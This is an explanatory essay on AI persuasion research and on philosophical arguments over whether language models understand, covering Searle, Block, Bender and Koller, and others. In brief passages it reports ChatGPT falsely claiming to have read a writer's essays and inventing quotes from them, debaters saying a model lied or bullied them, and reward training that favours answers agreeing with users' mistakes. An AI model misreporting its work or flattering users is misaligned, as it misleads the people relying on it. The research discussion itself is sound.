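Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied this idea to chatbots in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). They call speech "soft" bullshit if the speaker doesn't care whether it is true, and "hard" bullshit if the speaker also tries to mislead people about his aims. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, because its designers built it to imitate human writing, not to convey truths. Whether it also produces hard bullshit depends on whether it can have intentions. They prefer "bullshit" to "hallucination", the usual term for a chatbot's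 falsehoods, because they think "hallucination" wrongly suggests that the system has misperceived something.

Sarah Fisher gave a more qualified answer in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential* (2024). She agrees that a model can bullshit, in the sense of answering a factual question without assessing whether the answer is true. But she argues that suitable guardrails can prevent this, so whether a model bullshits depends on how developers build it. Training that rewards correct answers in mathematics gives a model's output some connection to truth. Frankfurt's description fits better when a system selects replies by their predicted effect on the listener, as the reward model in the *Science* persuasion study did.

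Indifference to truth is also different from a lack of understanding. An advertising copywriter may understand why a cold remedy doesn't work and praise it anyway. Even if Hicks and his co-authors are right that chatbots are indifferent to truth, we need other evidence to tell whether a chatbot understands what it writes.

### Fifty-one debates

In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, de Wynter and Yuan (2025) collected 51 debates and asked both people and models to evaluate them. In 10 debates, a person argued with ChatGPT. In 28, a person argued with GPT-4 Turbo, which had debating rules in its instructions. In the other 13, two models argued with each other. The human debaters were not professionals and chose topics on which they had strong opinions, such as whether cats are better than dogs or whether the UK should legalise cannabis.

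The rules came from a formal dialogue model, which specifies the moves a debater may make and the replies each move allows. A debater can assert a claim, ask whether it holds, demand a reason for it, withdraw it, or ask the opponent to resolve a contradiction. At each turn, GPT-4 Turbo also wrote a short statement of both sides' positions and strategies.

Afterwards, 11% of the people who debated the rule-guided model said they had changed their position, compared with 3% of those who debated ChatGPT. The 3% figure is puzzling, because even one person out of ten would be 10%. The preprint also gives conflicting figures for how often the human debater won, so its comparison of the two systems deserves little weight. Some participants praised the rule-guided model for follow-up questions that made them examine their own views. Others complained that it lied or tried to bully them.

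De Wynter and Yuan also tested how listeners reacted. They converted the debates to audio, with two similar male voices, so that the models would not benefit from their polished writing. Fifteen people listened in three groups of five. One group did not know AI was involved, and its members reported changing their position 62.0% of the time. Another group knew at least one speaker was an AI but not which, and reported a change 34.1% of the time. The last group knew which speakers were AI, and reported a change 34.9% of the time.

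Each group had five people, so a few easily persuaded listeners could account for much of the difference. The percentages are also self-reported, and even a slight change counted. When listeners rated their agreement with the topic before and after a debate, the unaware group's ratings moved only slightly and the informed groups' ratings hardly moved.

Still, the result fits the earlier finding that a warning about political bias made ChatGPT less persuasive. All three groups heard the same arguments, so the speakers' understanding can't explain a difference between the groups. If disclosure did cause the gap, an argument's persuasiveness depends partly on what listeners believe about the speaker, which makes it a poor measure of what the speaker understands.

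### Models as judges of the debates

De Wynter and Yuan therefore tested understanding in another way, by having models score the debates. Five professional annotators first scored the transcripts without knowing that some of the debaters were AI systems. GPT-4o, o3-mini, Phi-3.5 and DeepSeek R1 then scored them using the same guide. The researchers used only models that had not taken part in the debates, because a model might score its own text too highly.

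The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two judges give the same label 80% of the time, and chance alone would produce 60%, kappa is (0.8 − 0.6) ÷ (1 − 0.6), or 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The weighted version used here penalizes small disagreements less than large ones.

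| What the judge had to score | Possible scores | Highest agreement between a model and the human annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Does the speaker give reasons for the thesis? | 0 to 2 | 0.30 |
| Are the reasons consistent? | 0 to 2 | 0.61 |
| Are they relevant? | 0 to 2 | 0.61 |
| Do they support the thesis? | 0 to 2 | 0.37 |
| How convincing is the argument? | 0 to 2 | 0.49 |
| Does it deal with counterarguments? | 0 to 2 | 0.34 |
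| How many points does the argument earn? | −2 to 2 | 0.48 |
| Who won? | Either player, or a draw | 0.49 |

Agreement among the human annotators averaged 0.86 on the first seven questions but only 0.41 on who won. GPT-4o had the highest agreement with people, sometimes with instructions that an automatic procedure had refined, but no model's average exceeded 0.27.

The models also rarely called a draw. The annotators called one in 24% of debates, GPT-4o in 2%, and two of the models never did. On average, the models chose the second speaker, always an AI, as the winner in 62% of debates, compared with 37% for the annotators. The models were also less consistent with their own scoring, choosing the speaker to whom they had given more points 55% of the time on average, compared with 73% for the annotators.

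De Wynter and Yuan conclude that the models are persuasive but don't understand the dialogue, and that arguing successfully doesn't require understanding. In the abstract of the version published in July 2026, they write more cautiously that the models are "unable to show comprehension" of matters such as argument quality.

### Does poor judging show a lack of understanding?

The stronger conclusion assumes that anyone who understands an argument can score it much as trained annotators do. But people often understand something in practice without being able to analyse it. A native English speaker, for example, can use tenses correctly without being able to name them. Scoring arguments is only one way to use the concept of a reason. Giving reasons and answering objections are others, and the debating models did fairly well at those. The annotators, who didn't know that AI was involved, rated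 51% of the models' arguments as good, compared with 31% of the human debaters'.

The study also used different models to judge the debates than to take part in them. Even if GPT-4o cannot tell whether a speaker gave reasons, GPT-4 Turbo may still have understood the reasons it gave. A fairer test would ask each debating model to judge debates between people. All the models in the study are now old, and none was released after early 2025.

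The results give little reason to think that the best model, GPT-4o, was worse than a person at judging who won. Its agreement with the annotators was 0.49, slightly higher than their agreement with one another. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the researchers compared the model with the annotators' majority verdict, which is steadier than any one person's. But when trained people disagree this much, a model's disagreement with them is weak evidence that it fails to understand.

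The question of whether a speaker gave any reasons at all provides better evidence, because the answer depends little on taste. People agreed closely on the argument questions as a whole, but the best model reached only 0.30 on this one. The models often found no supporting reasons where the annotators found some. Part of the gap may be technical, because Phi-3.5 and DeepSeek R1 often ignored the requested answer format, and the preprint's charts combine unreadable answers with answers that a passage contained no argument.

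A model's judgments can be coherent even when they often differ from people's. Phi-3.5 agreed with the annotators no better than chance on three of the questions, but the winner it chose matched its own points 71% of the time, almost as often as the annotators' choices matched theirs.

These results are a good reason not to let the four models mark debates unsupervised. They are weaker evidence that models which argue well lack functional understanding of their arguments, because arguing and judging may be separate skills. *Under the Influence* (2026) compares models' persuasion, vigilance and task performance, and recommends monitoring the three separately.

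### What models and people find convincing

Researchers have also tested whether models can recognise which arguments convince people. In *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?*, Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) used 833 political debates from a website where readers voted on which side had argued more convincingly. They asked four models to name the more convincing side or call a tie, so guessing would be right about a third of the time. GPT-4 matched the majority vote in 60.5% of debates, about as often as individual voters matched the verdict of the other voters (60.7%).

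Rescala and colleagues describe this as human-level performance, but only GPT-4 achieved it on this task. GPT-3.5 scored 42.7%, and Llama 2 scored 24.9%, below chance. The models are now several generations old. They may also have seen some of the debates in training, although the researchers could not get GPT-4 to reproduce complete passages. The result still makes it hard to claim that no language model can tell which side argued better. It also shows that the human standard is low, since readers often disagree about who argued well.

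*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, August 2026) reached a less favourable result with newer models. The researchers used posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Posters mark replies that change their minds with the Greek letter delta. The researchers took 3,016 pairs of replies. In each pair, one reply had earned a delta and the other, to the same post, had not. They showed the replies one at a time to eight models, told each model to play the poster, and asked whether the reply had changed its view.

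The models agreed only slightly with the real posters. GPT-5.5 did best, with a kappa of 0.178, which means it was right about 59% of the time when guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o-mini did worst, at 0.079. Some models found arguments convincing too often and others too rarely, but they agreed with one another more than with people.

Longer replies and replies with links were more convincing to both people and models, and both were harder to persuade when the original post was long or used words such as "certainly". But people were more persuaded by replies that brought in new material, and models by replies that stayed close to the wording of the post. Confident language made replies more persuasive to people but had no reliable effect on the models. Replies that relied on emotion alone persuaded people 42% of the time and the models 24%, though there were only about 60 such replies.

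GPT-5.5 is a 2026 model, so newer models have not simply removed the differences that de Wynter and Yuan observed. But Lin Chen and colleagues warn against concluding that models are defective reasoners. A model that gives less weight to a confident tone might be reasoning better than the poster. The task also requires guessing one stranger's reaction, which people find hard too. When Rescala and colleagues told crowdworkers a voter's background and asked which side that voter would favour after a debate, the crowdworkers were right 40% of the time, and GPT-4 was right 44% of the time.

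Models and people can also respond alike to the same argument. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2026) found that people rated a commonsense answer as more plausible when given model-written reasons for it, and less plausible when given reasons against it. Other models' ratings shifted in similar patterns.

### Does a persuader need to understand the listener?

People often think that good persuaders work out what the other person is thinking. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested this with a game. Theory of mind is the ability to explain and predict people's actions from their beliefs and desires, and "planning" theory of mind means using that ability to change what someone thinks.

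In the game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular policy proposal out of three. Each proposal affects three things, such as how fast AI develops, how safe it is and how much the public trusts it. The persuader knows all nine effects, and the target doesn't know four of them. Telling the target about two particular effects will lead it to choose the persuader's proposal, but telling it about all of them will lead it to choose a different one. Success therefore depends on finding out what the target knows and wants, and then choosing what to reveal.

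In the first experiment, the target was a program that always chose the best proposal given its goals and the facts it had. It answered questions truthfully but never volunteered information. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, released in 2025, persuaded it 6% of the time, no better than chance, while human persuaders succeeded 29% of the time. When the researchers showed the persuaders the target's goals and facts, o3 succeeded 65% of the time and the humans 22%. With that information hidden, o3 asked fewer questions than the humans and revealed about twice as many facts.

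In the next experiment, people replaced the program as targets and were paid for choosing the best proposal. Even when o3 could not see what they knew and wanted, it persuaded 51% of them, compared with 34% for human persuaders. Moore and colleagues claim a statistically significant lead for o3 only when the persuader could see this information. Still, o3 did well against ordinary people after failing against a program that only the right facts could move, which recalls Socrates' point about crowds. The researchers also had to discard 182 of 413 games because the human target had chosen the wrong proposal before the conversation began.

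Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 can persuade without working out what a listener believes. The model may have used rhetoric, or people may have volunteered the information that the program withheld. They acknowledge that o3's failure against the program might reflect trouble planning several steps ahead or dealing with an unhelpful partner, rather than a lack of insight into other minds. The two experiments still show that a persuader's success with people can make it seem much better at finding out what they think than it is.

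Some evidence suggests that models track how a conversation is going. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana, 2025) applied linear probes to Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, as it processed conversations between other speakers. Linear probes are simple classifiers that predict a label from a fixed weighted sum of the numbers inside a model at some point in a text. Trained on about 100 examples of each kind, the probes could detect whether a persuasion attempt was succeeding, which kind of appeal the persuader was making, and aspects of the listener's personality.

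The probe for success separated successful from unsuccessful attempts perfectly by the second-last turn of AI-written conversations. It was less reliable on conversations between people about donating to charity. In one of them, its estimate of success dropped sharply when the listener refused to donate, but rose again when the speakers wished each other a nice day. The probe may therefore have picked up friendliness as well as persuasion. Its accuracy shows only that the information is present in the model, not that the model uses it. Llama was also only reading these conversations and did not try to persuade anyone.

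### Sounding as if one understands

A model can also generate text telling the listener that it understands. In *I understand your perspective*, first published in 2025, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) analyzed AI persuasion using the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's theory of communicative action. Habermas contrasts communicative action, which aims at mutual understanding, with strategic speech, which aims to get a result. In communicative action, speakers must be ready to defend what they say with reasons and to accept better reasons from others.

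Dönmez and Falenska had three models answer posts from ChangeMyView. They then used automatic classifiers to detect nine social signals in each text, including knowledge, trust, support, similarity and conflict. Nearly every model reply expressed trust, often by opening with the words "I understand your perspective". Human comments that had changed a poster's mind rarely did this. Successful comments were more likely than unsuccessful ones to convey knowledge or similarity to the poster. The models' replies conveyed each of these less often than the successful comments did.

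In 100 comparisons between a reply by GPT-3.5 and a human comment that had changed the poster's mind, crowdworkers still picked the model's reply as more likely to do so 83% of the time. They were guessing about someone else's reaction, so the study shows that people expect such replies to persuade but doesn't show whether they do.

The phrase "I understand your perspective" is weak evidence of understanding, because training on human preferences can make it common even when the model has not understood the post. The classifiers detect only what a text expresses, and Dönmez and Falenska do not test whether the model would defend its claims or give them up if given better reasons. By Habermas's standard, a model that developers instruct to change someone's mind looks more like a strategic speaker, even when its replies express a lot of trust and support.

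### Does persuasion by volume need understanding?

The persuasion experiments suggest that AI systems are more persuasive than people largely because they make more factual claims. It doesn't follow that they succeed without understanding. Suppose two speakers argue for rent controls, one making 12 relevant claims and the other 37. The number of claims may explain why the second speaker is more persuasive, but neither would persuade many people with claims about railway timetables. Relevance could be necessary for both speakers without explaining the difference between them.

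Choosing relevant claims may take little functional understanding, because a model could repeat a standard list of arguments for rent controls from its training text. Such a list is less useful when a listener raises her own objection. One participant in de Wynter and Yuan's study said the model asked good follow-up questions about every point the participant made. This suggests functional understanding, but it is weak evidence, because it is one person's opinion and the model's instructions specified when to question or challenge an opponent.

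An experiment could test how much persuasion depends on relevance and on answering objections. One group would talk with a model that responds to what they say. A second would receive the same number of accurate claims on the same issue, but taken from someone else's conversation, so the claims would not answer the listener's own objections. A third would receive as many accurate claims about something unrelated. If the first two groups changed their views equally, persuasion would depend little on answering objections. If all three did, the claims would not even need to be relevant, and Socrates' account of the orator would fit the chatbot closely.

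## What are the philosophical arguments over whether a machine can understand?

An experiment like that could show how much a chatbot's success depends on following an argument, a form of functional understanding. Many philosophers also ask whether the words mean anything to the system that produces them. In 1637 René Descartes treated conversation as a sure way to tell people from machines. He could imagine a machine that uttered words, but not one that gave a meaningful answer to whatever people said to it (Millière and Buckner, 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). Language models now come close to giving such answers, and people who know the models well still disagree about whether they understand.

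In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2023), Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer cite a 2022 survey that asked 480 language-processing researchers whether a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some nontrivial sense. 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that there may be more than one kind of understanding, and that each might suit different problems. People rely on concepts that let them grasp a new situation from a few examples, while language models draw on statistical patterns in far more text than anyone could read.

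Millière and Buckner add that researchers' assumptions about meaning and mind determine what they accept as evidence. Two people can therefore agree about everything a model does and still disagree about whether it understands.

### Searle's Chinese room

The best-known argument against machine understanding is in the philosopher John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle was responding to a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but the program could use its general information about restaurants to answer that he didn't. Some researchers claimed that such a program literally understood the story.

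Searle imagined doing the program's work himself. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People pass him sheets of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching symbols by their shapes and for choosing which symbols to send back. Without his knowledge, the sheets contain a story and questions about it, and the symbols he sends back are answers. The rules are so good that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. The argument runs:

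1. The man in the room does everything a computer does when it runs the program.
2. The man does not understand Chinese.
3. Therefore, running the program is not enough to understand Chinese.

The argument concerns intentional understanding. The man knows that one squiggle follows another, but not that any squiggle refers to hamburgers. Searle says the details of Schank's program make no difference, since a person could follow any program's rules in the same way. To run a language model, he would convert the symbols to numbers, multiply them by the model's weights and look up the next token.

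According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle's wider target is functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by their causal roles, not by the material that plays those roles. A functionalist can hold that silicon chips understand if their states interact in the right way.

Defenders of the **systems reply** argue that the man is only one part of a larger system, which also includes the rules, the notes and the stock of symbols. They say the whole system understands Chinese even though the man doesn't, much as a person understands English although no single neuron does.

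Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules, do all the calculations in his head and even work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle also considers the suggestion that the man would now contain two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. He replies that the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which shapes follow which.

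But that is what the two sides disagree about. A defender of the systems reply thinks that the Chinese subsystem may know more than shapes, and that the man's inability to notice this proves little. Searle accuses his opponents of assuming that the system understands, but they can fairly accuse him of making the opposite assumption.

Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett raised a related objection in *The Mind's I* (1981), arguing that Searle's story seems convincing because it invites readers to picture a man shuffling a few slips of paper. A language model that used 100 billion weights for each token would need about 200 billion multiplications and additions per token. At one operation per second, working nonstop, the man would take more than 6,000 years to produce a single token. People have no experience with such a process, so their confidence that the system understands nothing may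 be misplaced. Searle can reply that adding more steps of the same kind doesn't give the symbols meaning. The objection weakens the intuition behind his argument but doesn't show that the system understands.

The **robot reply** holds that the program would understand if it ran in a robot with a camera, arms and legs, because its symbols would then be causally connected to real things such as hamburgers. Searle points out that this already concedes that manipulating symbols isn't enough. He then imagines himself inside the robot, doing the program's work. Some symbols now come from the camera and some that he sends out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and is still only matching shapes. The same response would apply to current models that accept images, since a picture reaches the network as more numbers.

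Searle's answer works only if the man's knowledge determines what the symbols are about. Many philosophers think that what a word refers to depends partly on its causes and history, which a speaker may not know. On their view, the robot's connections to the world could help determine what the symbols are about, even though the man inside is unaware of those connections.

Searle denies only that anything could understand solely because it runs the right program. He argues that even a program that copied the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain would not be enough, because a man who understood no Chinese could reproduce the same pattern by opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes. But he regards the human brain as a machine that thinks, and he allows that an artificial machine could understand if it duplicated the brain's relevant causal powers, perhaps with a different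 chemistry. He does not identify these powers, so it is hard to say what engineers would have to add.

### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block asked whether sensible conversation guarantees intelligence. He used "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else. Alan Turing had proposed in 1950 that there would be good reason to treat a machine as intelligent if a judge couldn't tell it from a person by exchanging typed messages.

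Block imagined programmers writing down every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. A machine stores these conversations. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After each further remark, it does the same with the conversations that match everything typed so far.

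1. This machine could reply sensibly to anything a person typed during the hour.
2. It has no intelligence of its own, because it only repeats replies that its programmers thought of.
3. Therefore, the ability to reply sensibly does not guarantee intelligence, and it matters how a system produces its replies.

Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man's brilliant moves are not evidence that he is brilliant himself.

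Block's argument also bears on functional understanding. His machine would give excellent answers about antibiotics, even about cases no doctor had met before, so judged by performance it would have functional understanding. But its programmers would have anticipated every one of those cases, and it could not answer a question they had left out. Anyone who finds it absurd to say that this machine understands antibiotics must think understanding requires more than reliable answers.

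Hanoch Ben-Yami replies in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) that the linguistic behaviour of Block's machine, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. If he is right, a good enough examiner could expose the machine just by questioning it, perhaps about this morning's news. Block anticipated that question and answered that an intelligent castaway wouldn't know the news either, and that the programmers could make the machine imitate a castaway.

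### Why a language model can't be Block's machine

Block needed only a machine that was logically possible, and he knew that the list would be enormous. He started from an estimate that English has about 10<sup>30</sup> grammatical sentences of 20 words. He then supposed, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10<sup>15</sup> of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, the number of possible conversations is:

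(10<sup>15</sup>)<sup>100</sup> = 10<sup>1500</sup>

Block also described a smaller version that stores only one reply to each thing the other person might say. That person contributes 50 of the 100 sentences, so this version still needs (10<sup>15</sup>)<sup>50</sup>, or 10<sup>750</sup>, branches, far more than the roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms in the observable universe.

A language model with a trillion weights, each stored in 16 bits, can hold 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> bits, or 2 terabytes. On Block's figures there are 10<sup>15</sup> possible opening remarks, so the model has about one bit for every 60 of them. That is too little to store a separate reply to each opening remark, let alone to every remark that might follow. It also couldn't have learned all the replies from its training text, because ten trillion tokens contain fewer than a trillion 20-word sentences, or less than one for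 every thousand possible openings.

A model that replies sensibly to most of these remarks must use the same stored patterns for many of them. Millière and Buckner also cite direct evidence for this. Models memorise some passages word for word, but they also produce text that isn't in their training data, and researchers have found limits on how much models can memorise.

This rules out a complete table, though not every unimpressive mechanism. Block suggested a hybrid machine with a smaller table and some tricks from ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum built in the 1960s. ELIZA looked for key words, so if someone mentioned their father, it might ask what else came to mind about him. Millière and Buckner describe a more serious modern version of the worry, which is that models may succeed on questions that resemble their training examples and fail when a question has a different underlying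 structure. Block's argument gives researchers a reason to look for such failures and to study what happens inside the model.

### The octopus and the stochastic parrot

Another group of arguments starts from the fact that developers train language models on text. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the symbol grounding problem. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary would find that every definition led only to more Chinese words. Harnad argued that some symbols must connect to things in another way, such as through the senses, before the others can mean anything.

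Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar idea to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define form as the observable part of language, such as sounds, marks and bytes, and meaning as the relation between form and what speakers intend to communicate, which is usually about something outside language.

Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands and chatting through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is so good at detecting patterns that it learns to predict each person's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers one of them in the other's place, and she doesn't notice the change. The octopus gets through small talk and responds plausibly when she describes her new coconut catapult. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. Bender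 and Koller say that the octopus couldn't help, because it doesn't know what the words "bear" and "stick" refer to.

1. Meaning relates linguistic forms to something other than forms.
2. A system trained only on text receives only forms.
3. Nobody can learn such a relation from one side of it alone.
4. Therefore, a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning.

Bender and Koller's main conclusion concerns intentional understanding, but they also use the bear story to predict a functional failure, and that prediction has held up badly. They printed some poor answers to the bear question by GPT-2, a model from 2019, but current chatbots can give sensible advice about keeping a bear away with a stick. This doesn't refute the claim about intentional understanding, because an octopus that had overheard enough conversations about bears might give good advice without connecting the word "bear"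 to any animal.

Bender returned to the subject with Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). Much of the paper is about the environmental impact of large models and the biases in their training data, but it also calls a language model a "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means governed by chance) because the model strings words together according to probabilities, without reference to meaning. The paper argues that readers who find the text coherent are supplying the meaning themselves, and it calls their impression "an illusion arising from our singular human understanding of language" (quoted in Stone and Stojnić, *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, 2026).

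The claim that a model only strings words together risks what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, the mistake of treating a training objective as a complete description of what the trained system does.

Bender and Koller's argument is more careful than that because it rests on what the training data contain. That also makes it apply less clearly to today's chatbots. They restricted their claim to systems that learn from form alone and allowed that other kinds of data could help. Developers now train many models on images and on people's judgements of their answers, so the second premise is no longer strictly true of those models.

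### Where could meaning come from?

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reject the first premise in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). They argue that much of a word's meaning comes from its conceptual role, which is how the concept relates to other concepts. "Antibiotic" gets much of its meaning from its connections to bacteria, infection, prescriptions and resistance. People also understand "unicorn" and "justice" without being able to point to either. If a model's internal states are related in similar ways, they could have similar meanings. Piantadosi and Hill say that researchers must examine those states to find out, because the training objective doesn't settle the question.

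Conceptual role seems to suit explanatory understanding, which also depends on how concepts such as antibiotics and cell walls are related. It is less clear that relations among concepts can determine what the concepts are about. In 1975 Hilary Putnam imagined a distant planet with a liquid that looks and tastes like water but is chemically different. Before anyone knew chemistry, "water" would have played the same role in people's thinking on both planets, yet it would have referred to different liquids. Piantadosi and Hill can accept this, because they claim only that meaning doesn't always need reference.

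Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024) that a language model's words may refer to things in the world. Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because he belonged to a community that included people who could. Similarly, someone who never met Aristotle can refer to him because a long chain of speakers passed on the name. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the words in a model's training text have histories like these. Bender and Koller's octopus heard people use "bear" to talk about bears, and this history may be enough for its own word to refer to them.

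Speakers may also have to intend to use a word as others do. The philosopher Saul Kripke thought that someone who learns a name has to intend to use it with the same reference as the person they learned it from. If a language model has no intentions, it can't meet that condition.

Stone and Stojnić reply that people don't always meet this requirement either. A speaker who wants to say "tennis racket" may accidentally say "tennis bat". The word is still "bat", so the speaker's intention can't determine which word it is. Stone and Stojnić argue that which word it is depends on the item the speaker's language system selected, and on that item's historical connection to the occasion when someone first coined the word. They think the patterns that language models learn can play a similar role.

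They also imagine a doctor who points to Room 9 and tells a nurse that the patient should have her medication in two hours. The doctor doesn't know that two patients have swapped rooms and that his watch has stopped. The nurse treats the wrong woman at the wrong time and can still truthfully claim to have followed instructions. What the doctor said was meaningful even though it didn't match what he had in mind.

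Stone and Stojnić call meaning "a low bar", and they don't claim that a chatbot itself means anything. A leaflet can refer to antibiotics and make true statements about them without understanding anything. No designer chose the chatbot's sentences, unlike those in a leaflet or a bank's form letter, but the same distinction between the text and its source applies. If Mandelkern and Linzen or Stone and Stojnić are right, the stochastic parrot argument is wrong about the text, but the system may still lack intentional understanding.

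In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière distinguish five things that people mean by "grounding" and argue that the important one is referential grounding, or having internal states that are about things in the world. According to the theories they draw on, a state is about bacteria if it carries information about bacteria and evolution or learning preserved it for that reason. The state then has a function that it can fail to perform, so the system can misrepresent the world.

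Training on human feedback could meet this condition. When raters reward a true answer about bacteria and penalise a false one, facts about bacteria affect which internal states training preserves. Mollo and Millière argue that neither images nor a robot body is necessary or sufficient for the missing connection, though people often assume that adding them would provide it. A system could learn patterns in pictures without using those patterns to track anything beyond the pictures.

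The argument that feedback can make a model's internal states about the world depends on what the feedback rewards. Stone and Stojnić point out that reward models track the preferences of crowd workers, who often favour answers that support a user's mistake. If training preserved a state because it produced answers that raters liked, there is less reason to think that the state is about, say, bacteria. Rewarding correct mathematics or working code avoids part of this problem, but it connects the model to proofs and programs rather than to medicine.

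### Competence without comprehension

Daniel Dennett thought these debates went wrong by treating understanding as something a system either has or lacks. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he used "competence without comprehension" for the ability to do something well without knowing what one is doing or why. Termites build elaborate mounds although no termite has a plan, and a calculator adds correctly without knowing what arithmetic is.

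People sometimes use the phrase to dismiss language models, as if competence and comprehension were two separate ingredients and models had only the first. Dennett held that comprehension is made of competences. His argument can be put like this:

1. People understand things.
2. A person's brain consists of parts that do not understand anything.
3. Therefore, parts without understanding can together produce understanding.
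4. Therefore, the simplicity of each step in a computer does not show that the whole computer lacks understanding.

This supports the systems reply to Searle. It also suggests that functional and explanatory understanding come in degrees. A system that can apply the rule about antibiotics has some competence, and it has more if it can also explain the rule, notice an exception and correct its own mistake. At some point it becomes reasonable to say that the system understands the rule. Dennett denied that intentional understanding was something further, because he thought that human thoughts also get their meaning from a design process, evolution.

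Searle can accept the first three steps, since he agrees that the brain is a machine. He would say that neurons produce understanding through their causal powers, and that the formal steps in a program have no such powers. He also accepts that understanding comes in degrees, and says he understands French less well than English, and German less well than French. But he insists that an adding machine understands nothing, and that more of the same operations would not change that. Dennett's argument shows that a system made of mindless parts can understand, but it does not show that a language model has the right parts. In 2023, Dennett warned against AI systems that pass for human, which he called "counterfeit people".

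### The case for full attribution

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever make a much bolder claim. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), they argue that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent, which can believe, know and want things as well as understand them. Their argument begins with ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France. In outline:

1. People can observe ChatGPT understanding and answering questions.
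2. A system that does these things must also have a network of other mental states, including beliefs and desires.
3. Therefore, ChatGPT has beliefs, desires and the other states that make up a mind.

Cappelen and Dever's argument covers intentional as well as functional understanding. They think people who say ChatGPT understands a question mean it literally and aren't pretending or speaking loosely. They also say their argument doesn't depend on functionalism being true.

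Cappelen and Dever identify two common mistakes in arguments against machine understanding. One is the "Just an X" fallacy, which starts from the fact that ChatGPT completes text and concludes that it does nothing else. A van Gogh painting consists of pigment and oil, but it is also a work of art. A sceptic could reply that text prediction explains everything the system does. Cappelen and Dever answer that nobody has shown this, and that the sceptic can't just assume understanding isn't one of the things to explain.

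The other mistake, which they call the Performance–Existence Fallacy, is to treat poor performance as proof that there is no mind. Children give irrelevant answers and invent things, but they plainly have thoughts. This is a reason not to take the experiment in which language models judged debates badly as proof that the models have no mind.

Critics can question the observations that Cappelen and Dever start from. Stone and Stojnić discuss a 2025 conversation in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It praised the essays and said it was reading "every word", but it hadn't retrieved them, and it quoted lines she had never written. An observer who trusted the conversation would have reported that ChatGPT was reading essays. Cappelen and Dever point out that people also make things up. That is a fair reply to someone who cites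 ChatGPT's mistakes as evidence that it has no mind, but it does less to show that observers can tell what ChatGPT is doing.

Block's machine poses a similar problem. Anyone chatting with it would also observe it answering questions, and could then credit it with beliefs and desires. Cappelen and Dever would have to accept that conclusion or explain why the observation is mistaken. The obvious explanation is that the machine only looks up replies, but people can't learn that from the conversation alone.

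Stone and Stojnić also ask what an intention would be in a system like ChatGPT. On common philosophical accounts, someone who forms an intention commits to a course of action and stops considering options that conflict with it. Developers train chatbots to produce text that a reward model scores highly, and it isn't clear that this involves any such commitment. The reward model also doesn't have to give higher scores to text that conveys a particular thought. Stone and Stojnić criticize Cappelen and Dever for not exploring these questions.

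They describe the whole dispute as a choice among three claims that can't all be true:

- Chatbots produce meaningful language.
- Meaningful language requires an intention to communicate.
- Chatbots have no intention to communicate.

Bender and her co-authors reject the first claim, and Cappelen and Dever reject the third. Stone and Stojnić reject the second, which lets them say that a chatbot's statement is false without deciding whether the chatbot has a mind.

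### What would change each side's mind?

The positions require different things of a system, and only some of those requirements are open to experiment.

| Position | What a system would need | Could tests of a model settle whether it qualifies? |
|---|---|---|
| Searle | Causal powers equal to those that produce understanding in the brain | No, if they test only its behaviour or its program |
| Block | Sensible replies that come from sufficiently rich internal processing | Partly, by showing how it produces them |
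| Bender and Koller | Training that connects words to what speakers mean by them | Not for a model trained only on text |
| Piantadosi and Hill | Internal states related to one another much as human concepts are | Yes, by examining those states |
| Mandelkern and Linzen, on reference only | Words with the right history, and perhaps membership of a language community | Mostly no, because it depends on the theory of reference |
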